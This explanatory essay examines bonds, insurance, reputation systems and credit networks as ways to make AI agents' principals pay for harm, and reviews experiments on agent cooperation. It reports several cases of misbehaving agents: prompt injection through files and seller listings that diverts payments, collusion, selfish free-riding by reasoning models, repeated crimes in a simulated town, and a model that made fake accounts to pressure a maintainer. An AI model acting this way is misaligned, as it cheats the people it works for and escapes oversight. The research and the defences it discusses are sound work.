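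Legal personhood would let an agent own assets and use them to pay for harm it causes, as a company does. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue for giving advanced AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue, mainly to reduce the risk of conflict rather than to compensate victims. They use game theory to argue that humans and AI systems with conflicting goals would gain more from continued trade than from attacking each other, but only if the AI systems could keep what they earned.

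In the case of the leaked list, legal personhood for agents could make matters worse. A principal could give each agent 1,000 dollars, keep the rest, and create another agent after every lawsuit. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring each agent to hold capital or insurance, or by keeping the principal liable as well. Most of the protection for victims would then come from those rules rather than from personhood. The threat of losing its assets would also deter an agent only if it cared about keeping them.

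### An insurer as a voucher

An insurer can link strangers the way a well-connected neighbour does in a credit network. The firm doesn't know the cleaning company, but it trusts the insurer to pay, and the insurer in effect gives the company a 100,000-dollar credit line. A TrustDavis reference works similarly, except that an insurer can spread its losses over many more clients.

The insurer also has a reason to find out how careful each client is. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes setting the premium by adjusting the expected loss for the system's safeguards, the industry and the chance of many failures at once, then dividing by one minus the profit margin. Suppose the cleaning company does 1,000 jobs a year and the insurer wants a 20% margin. Without the adjustments, the premium is 12,500 dollars a year with the check and 125,000 without it. The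 check costs 5,000 dollars a year, so the company has a strong reason to run it. But the check and the premium together take 17,500 of its 20,000-dollar profit, so it will probably have to charge more for each job.

Insurers have few past claims from which to estimate these risks, and the technology changes faster than claims accumulate. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to test the agents themselves. Tests on realistic tasks help estimate how often an agent fails, while deliberate attacks show how bad a failure could be. An insurer might also check that an agent never has more than two of three risky abilities: reading untrusted content, seeing private data, and either communicating with outsiders or making important changes. Then an attacker who hides instructions in a web page can't get the agent to find the customer list and send it out. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*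 (2026) likewise proposes estimating losses from an agent's observed behaviour.

Insurers have done this kind of work before. They helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment for fire hazards, and they charge less to insure property in towns with better fire services. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance and so has an interest in being optimistic about this market, but these precedents don't depend on forecasts for it.

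Liability insurance usually excludes deliberate cheating, which a bond can cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the absence of deliberate wrongdoing among the conditions that make a risk insurable. If the cleaning company's owner tells its agent to take 100 dollars and deliver nothing, a liability insurer will normally refuse to pay. A *surety*, a company that guarantees someone else's obligation, can pay the customer and then try to recover the money from the cheat. It needs some confidence that the cheat will still have money, so it may ask for a deposit first.

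### What insurers sell in 2026

In November 2026 the insurer Cowbell announced a policy for small and medium-sized US businesses that use AI agents, with cover available from 1 January 2027. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), the policy applies when an AI tool exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval, leaks data, produces inaccurate output or is manipulated. It may cover funds the business has lost and not recovered, runaway computing charges, and legal claims by others.

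Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, reports that the terms of Cowbell's policy depend partly on how closely the business monitors its agents, how much authority the agents have and what controls apply to them. In one of Cowbell's examples, a bookkeeper's agent files clients' tax returns using outdated rates, and the clients sue the bookkeeper for their penalties. A firm suing over a badly merged customer list would be in much the same position as those clients. Cowbell will sell the policy on a "non-admitted" basis, which generally means that a state's guarantee fund won't pay claims if the insurer fails.

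Other companies already sell cover for particular AI risks. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and Armilla covers false outputs and broader AI liability. Trout and colleagues report that specialised policies cover at most 50 million dollars, and describe them as expensive and often narrow. A startup called Harbor launched in October with 10 million dollars in funding. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk.

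Older policies may or may not cover agents. Trout and colleagues estimate that in March 2026 over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was in policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. A cyber policy usually pays after a security event such as a break-in. But Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) explains that an agent can cause a loss using access its owner deliberately gave it. Most cyber insurers are clarifying their wording instead of excluding AI, but some general liability insurers now use standard clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI.

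Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They counted a threat as covered if an insurer's public description named it, so their comparison shows what insurers advertise. A buyer would need to read the contract to know whether the insurer would pay, and nobody has published enough claims data to show how often insurers pay.

### When many agents fail together

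Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 cleaning companies like the one in the example, all of which run the check. Together they do a million jobs a year and cause about 100 leaks, which cost 10 million dollars in total. Their premiums come to 12.5 million dollars, enough to cover 125 leaks. If leaks are independent, there would be more than 125 in fewer than one year in 100.

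Suppose all 1,000 companies use the same language model, and one flaw makes each of them leak a list in the same week. The claims would come to 100 million dollars, or eight years of premiums. An insurer with 20 million dollars could pay only 20 percent of that, and the companies themselves have only 1,000 dollars each.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for over 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Leung and colleagues regard this concentration as the only new limit on what insurers can cover. The danger is smaller if operators can switch quickly to another provider's model, but switching won't recover a leaked list. A court ruling that expands liability could also increase claims against thousands of operators at once, even if their agents have nothing in common.

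Trust networks have the same weakness. Suppose 40% of a participant's 1,250 dollars in credit lines went to agents using one model. A shared fault could cost the participant 500 dollars at once. The participant's own IOUs might then become worthless, and the loss would spread to people who had never trusted the faulty agents. The theorem about cut capacity would still hold, but the cut would include every credit line to an agent using that model. With separate bonds, one operator's failure doesn't use up another's deposit, but each bond still covers only 1,000 dollars of a 100,000-dollar leak.

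Insurers mostly protect themselves by setting low coverage limits and excluding failures of the underlying model. Trout and colleagues call this exclusion the most workable approach for now, but it leaves operators unable to pay damages in exactly the cases where the most victims need compensation. It may also be hard to apply, because without detailed records nobody may be able to tell whether the model or the operator's settings caused a leak.

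An insurer could instead limit its total cover for agents that depend on any one model, much as a trust network makes identities behind one link share its capacity. It would have to know which model each client uses and notice when a client switches. Trout and colleagues also suggest that model developers form a mutual insurer, which would cover their losses and give them a reason to inspect one another's safety. But the mutual could also run out of money if several developers failed together. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to withstand losses in the low tens of billions of dollars and would leave most of the cost of larger disasters to governments. Taxpayers would then pay for harm they had no practical way to prevent, unless the government charged developers and operators for the protection in advance.

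## How AI agents behave when misconduct is costly

Bonds, lost trust and insurance premiums fall on the principal, but the agent does the work, such as cleaning a customer list. A penalty can change the agent's work only if the principal or the agent reacts to it.

After losing a 160-dollar bond, the owner of the cleaning business, who is the agent's principal, can switch to a better model, test the agent on sample lists, have a person check doubtful merges, or stop telling the agent to take payment and deliver nothing. None of this requires the agent to care about the bond, but the owner has to notice the loss and care about it.

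The agent might also react by itself, for example by running a check it would otherwise skip. A language model has no savings to protect, so whether it does so depends on its training and instructions. It needs information about the bond and a tendency to protect its principal's money. An instruction to maximise profit could make a model avoid penalties, but it could also make the model cheat whenever the penalty is too small.

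Some agents do harm without choosing to cheat. If an agent merges the records of two customers named J. Smith because it takes them for one person, a larger bond won't deter it, since it doesn't know it is doing anything wrong. If instructions hidden in a file have hijacked the agent, it is working for an attacker who doesn't lose the bond. Only the principal can respond in these cases, usually by changing the software or limiting what the agent can do.

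Most experiments on this subject use points or play money, so the agents' owners lose nothing. They show how agents react to penalties, but not how their owners would.

### Reputation and the choice of partners

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests a system called RepuNet on 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. After each encounter, an agent describes its partner's behaviour in words and scores it from −1 to 1. The agent also assesses its own reputation, may gossip about the partner, and decides whether to keep dealing with the partner.

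The agents faced three dilemmas. In the first, the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing. In the second, agents decided whether to join an energy-saving programme that was inconvenient for them but good for everyone. In the third, an investor handed over money that doubled, and the partner could share it as agreed or keep more. The table gives average cooperation rates at the end of five runs.

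| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added little, perhaps because the agents seldom used it to warn each other. About 90% of the gossip that Ren and colleagues analysed was praise.

The effect of reputation is large, but some of it may come from the prompts. RepuNet repeatedly prompts agents to consider how others see them, which could encourage good behaviour even if no partner ever left. Some agents also started with cooperative personalities, and none could escape a bad record by changing its name.

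Reputation had a much smaller effect in Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues' *CoopEval* (2026). Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, played four short games and were told to maximise their own points. On a scale from 0% (everyone cheats) to 100% (everyone cooperates), the models scored 7% without any safeguard. Showing them their partner's recent record raised this to 32%. Adding the records of the partner's earlier partners lowered it to 23%, possibly because the models handled the longer histories badly. When the models played repeatedly with the same partner, they scored 59%.

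In *CoopEval*, players were paired at random, so those with a bad record still got partners, whereas RepuNet's agents could stop dealing with agents that cheated. The two studies also used different models and prompts, but if the ability to refuse a partner explains their different results, that favours credit networks, whose members can withdraw a credit line.

Tewolde and colleagues also calculated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever models earned the most. Cooperation rose to 99% or more with repeated play, contracts, or a mediator that could play on the agents' behalf, but fell to 2% without any safeguard. Of the work in these experiments, this calculation comes closest to testing how principals react, but it assumes that users can tell which model serves them best.

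Real users may not notice when their agent gets them a worse deal. In Anthropic's Project Deal, Claude agents traded real goods on behalf of 69 employees over a week and closed 186 deals. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports that people with stronger models got better outcomes, and those with weaker ones didn't notice. A forfeited bond would be harder to overlook than a slightly worse price.

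### Contracts, courts and enforced trades

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) compared eight arrangements in a simulated market of 18 traders, all running on DeepSeek-V3 and told to care only about their own points. Each trader made one of three goods, losing 1 point for each unit it made and gaining 3 points for each unit it consumed of the other two. A trader could cheat by accepting a trade, taking the goods and sending nothing back. From round 51, programs that always cheated joined the market, and by round 151 they made up 16 of its 34 traders.

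| Arrangement | Points per honest trader, rounds 1–50 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral program carries out the trade if both sides ask it to | 359 | 1,556 |
| Public reputation scores, and traders can drop partners | 339 | 1,352 |
| A regulator automatically fines and suspends frequent cheats | 318 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a 6-point penalty for breach | 271 | 1,130 |
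| Public reputation scores alone | 283 | 1,105 |
| A court that charges 1 point to hear a complaint | 206 | 852 |
| Traders can pay to punish others | 189 | 685 |

Like escrow, the neutral program prevented either side from keeping the other's goods without paying. But it charged nothing, never cheated, and could always detect whether the goods had arrived. Escrow for a cleaned customer list also requires someone to check the quality of the work, which was unnecessary in this market.

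Reputation scores helped only when traders could also drop partners, which fits the difference between RepuNet and *CoopEval*. The contracts mostly discouraged trade. Traders completed 2,717 trades with contracts and 12,563 when they could only send messages. One side broke 708 of the 3,330 signed contracts that fell due, even though the penalty was worth twice as much as a unit of goods. Some of those breaches presumably came from the programmed cheats, which no penalty could deter.

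In *CoopEval*, contracts did best, at 80%, ahead of mediation at 70%. The players proposed contracts, voted for one and then decided whether to accept it, all within a short game. Contracts may therefore suit agents with one clear deal to make better than agents that have to negotiate a new deal for every small trade.

Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once, so chance could explain some of the differences. They later replaced the programmed cheats with language models that had hostile instructions. The strongest version of these attackers cut honest traders' points by 13%, but the first version raised them by 14%. Ng and Shen suggest that the first version gave honest traders more trading partners. If chance caused the rise instead, it could also explain the neutral program's 15% lead over second place.

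### Agents that carry on after a penalty

Punishment makes people more cooperative in some laboratory games, but it doesn't reliably do the same for language models. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) covers a game in which players contribute tokens to a shared pot and can pay to punish each other. The option to punish raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered language models' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on the model's size.

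In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents chose in each round between a group that could punish its members and one that couldn't. Ng and Shen report that conventional models contributed 69% to 94% of what they could, while models trained to reason at length contributed 27% to 63% and explicitly argued for leaving contributions to others. Better reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee better conduct, because it may lead a model to the selfish choice.

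There is some evidence in the other direction. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite *Law in Silico*, an experiment in which simulated offenders committed fewer crimes when they expected harsher punishment. Each offender made only one decision, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent behaves after being punished.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues studied how AI agents respond to penalties for misconduct in a simulated town of ten agents, all running on the same Grok model. The agents could work, talk and vote, but also steal, punch, intimidate and burn buildings. If someone reported a crime and the town could prove it, the offender lost points that determined its pay. After half of the penalties, the offender committed another crime within about one game hour.

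One agent committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 penalties. Its instructions told it to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict. The other nine agents committed 28 crimes when proof depended on witnesses and 11 when a signed record made proof certain. They may have committed fewer because proof was certain, or just because a sentence in their prompts said a reported crime was always proven.

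By the rule for sizing a bond, the penalties were also too small. An agent gained 80 points by intimidating someone and lost 210 if a report was proven, but agents reported only a third of crimes. Even if every report had been proven, the expected penalty would have been about 69 points, less than the gain. The experiment therefore can't show how a large enough penalty would have affected the agents' behavior. In earlier runs, though, crime didn't clearly fall when the researchers removed the benefits of those points, which suggests that the agents weren't calculating very carefully.

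The researchers then divided the agents among three organisations and had one organisation run the town dishonestly. It rejected all 42 complaints about its own agents' crimes. Agents of the other two organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, so they didn't learn that complaining was useless. All the agents still ran on the same model, and the organisations were labels in a simulation, with no real owners. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also designed the record system they were testing, but they registered their plans in advance and published the data.

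### Deposits against collusion

*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a bond. Each agent pays a deposit when it joins a group and forfeits it if another member exposes it for colluding. The informer receives a reward, but must put down a separate deposit that it loses if the report is false. In simulations and with physical robots, this scheme brought the group's performance close to its level without collusion.

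The design depends on agents responding to payoffs and on an honest manager judging the reports. Neither is guaranteed in a market of strangers. The rewards and penalties were also used together, so the overall result doesn't show what effect the deposit would have by itself.

An agent's history can matter as much as its current incentives. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) compares GPT-6-Luna agents that remembered colluding with copies whose memories the researchers had wiped. Both had the same reward for colluding, but the agents that remembered accepted 50 of 60 verdicts without the supporting log, while the wiped copies accepted 5 of 60. A principal who loses a bond because of such an agent can erase its memory, which may do more good than telling the agent about the bond.

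### Simulated marketplaces

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested purchasing agents in Microsoft's simulated market, where agents search for businesses, negotiate and pay. The agents chose among up to 300 invented restaurants or building contractors. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time. An agent that buys this way may choose a seller that hasn't posted a bond without ever seeing that the second seller has.

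Some sellers displayed fake awards or hid instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tricks. GPT-4o and two small open models didn't, and hidden instructions often diverted all their payments to the dishonest seller. A seller could claim a fake bond as easily as a fake award, so ordinary software should confirm that the money is there before the agent reads the seller's description.

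*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated whitewashing in a market where twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers and one principal controlled several of the sellers. The principal advertised bad cars as good ones, and whenever a seller's share of positive ratings fell below 30%, it replaced that seller with a new identity that started at 80%. The principal took less than 5% of revenue when it controlled 3 of the 12 sellers, and 10% to 17%, depending on the buyers' model, when it controlled 9.

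The buyers were thus fairly good at avoiding bad cars, but partly because they bought less. Bids fell from about 10 to 6 per round as the number of false sellers rose from 3 to 9, so honest sellers probably lost business too. Telling buyers to compare each car's price, description and seller rating cut the cheat's share by about 30% when it ran half the sellers.

The identity changes in *Agent Bazaar* were scripted, like the attacks in AgentValve's tests. But agents may also create false identities unprompted. The UK's AI Security Institute disclosed in August that a model under test had made fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*).

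| Experiment | What was at stake | Could a cheat change its name? | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Points | No | Until cooperation settled |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Points | No | One round, or about five on average |
| Ng and Shen | Points | No | 200 rounds |
| Hyland-Wood and colleagues | Points and game credits | No | Two or three simulated days |
| Bansal and colleagues | Play money | No | One shopping task per customer |
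| Karten and colleagues | Play money | Yes, by script | 50 rounds |
| Project Deal | Real goods | Not studied | One week |

Project Deal is the only one of these with real property at stake, and it didn't test penalties.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tested whether bonds or credit lines reduce misconduct by current agents that belong to different principals. An easy first step would be to add bonds to Magentic Marketplace, which can accommodate new features such as refunds and ratings. With play money, however, this would show only how the agents react.

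In a fuller test, researchers would recruit real principals and let them choose their own models and instructions and keep what they earned. Their agents could clean customer lists containing hidden test pairs, as in the escrow example, so that the researchers could detect bad work even when the buyer and the judge missed it.

An experiment would randomly assign each principal to ratings alone, a bond too small to make cheating unprofitable, or a bond large enough to do so. It would let sellers take new names at any time, because ratings would otherwise look more effective than they are. Testing credit lines would require several separate markets, because one member's default affects the others.

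To find out whether the agents or their principals were responding to the bond, the researchers could compare two groups. In one, the principals would stand to lose real money, but their agents wouldn't know about the bond. Any improvement would have to come from the principals, and records of when they changed models or instructions would help explain it. In the other group, the agents would know about the bond, but the researchers would promise to refund the principals for any loss. Less cheating in this group would suggest that the agents themselves were responding.

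Some lists should also contain hidden instructions, so that the researchers can count hijackings separately from honest mistakes and deliberate cheating. A bond probably wouldn't reduce hijackings until principals had time to improve their software, so the test would have to last for months.

The experiment would also have to be large. If 10% of jobs are bad with ratings alone, researchers would need about 430 independent jobs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 5%. But jobs by the same principal's agents tend to succeed or fail together. With 20 jobs per principal and a correlation of 0.2 between those jobs, each group would need about 2,060 jobs from 103 principals, which would cost 206,000 dollars at 100 dollars a job.

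The researchers would also need to record how many honest sellers left because they couldn't afford the bond, and how much useful work went undone. A market can have little misconduct simply because hardly anyone trades in it.
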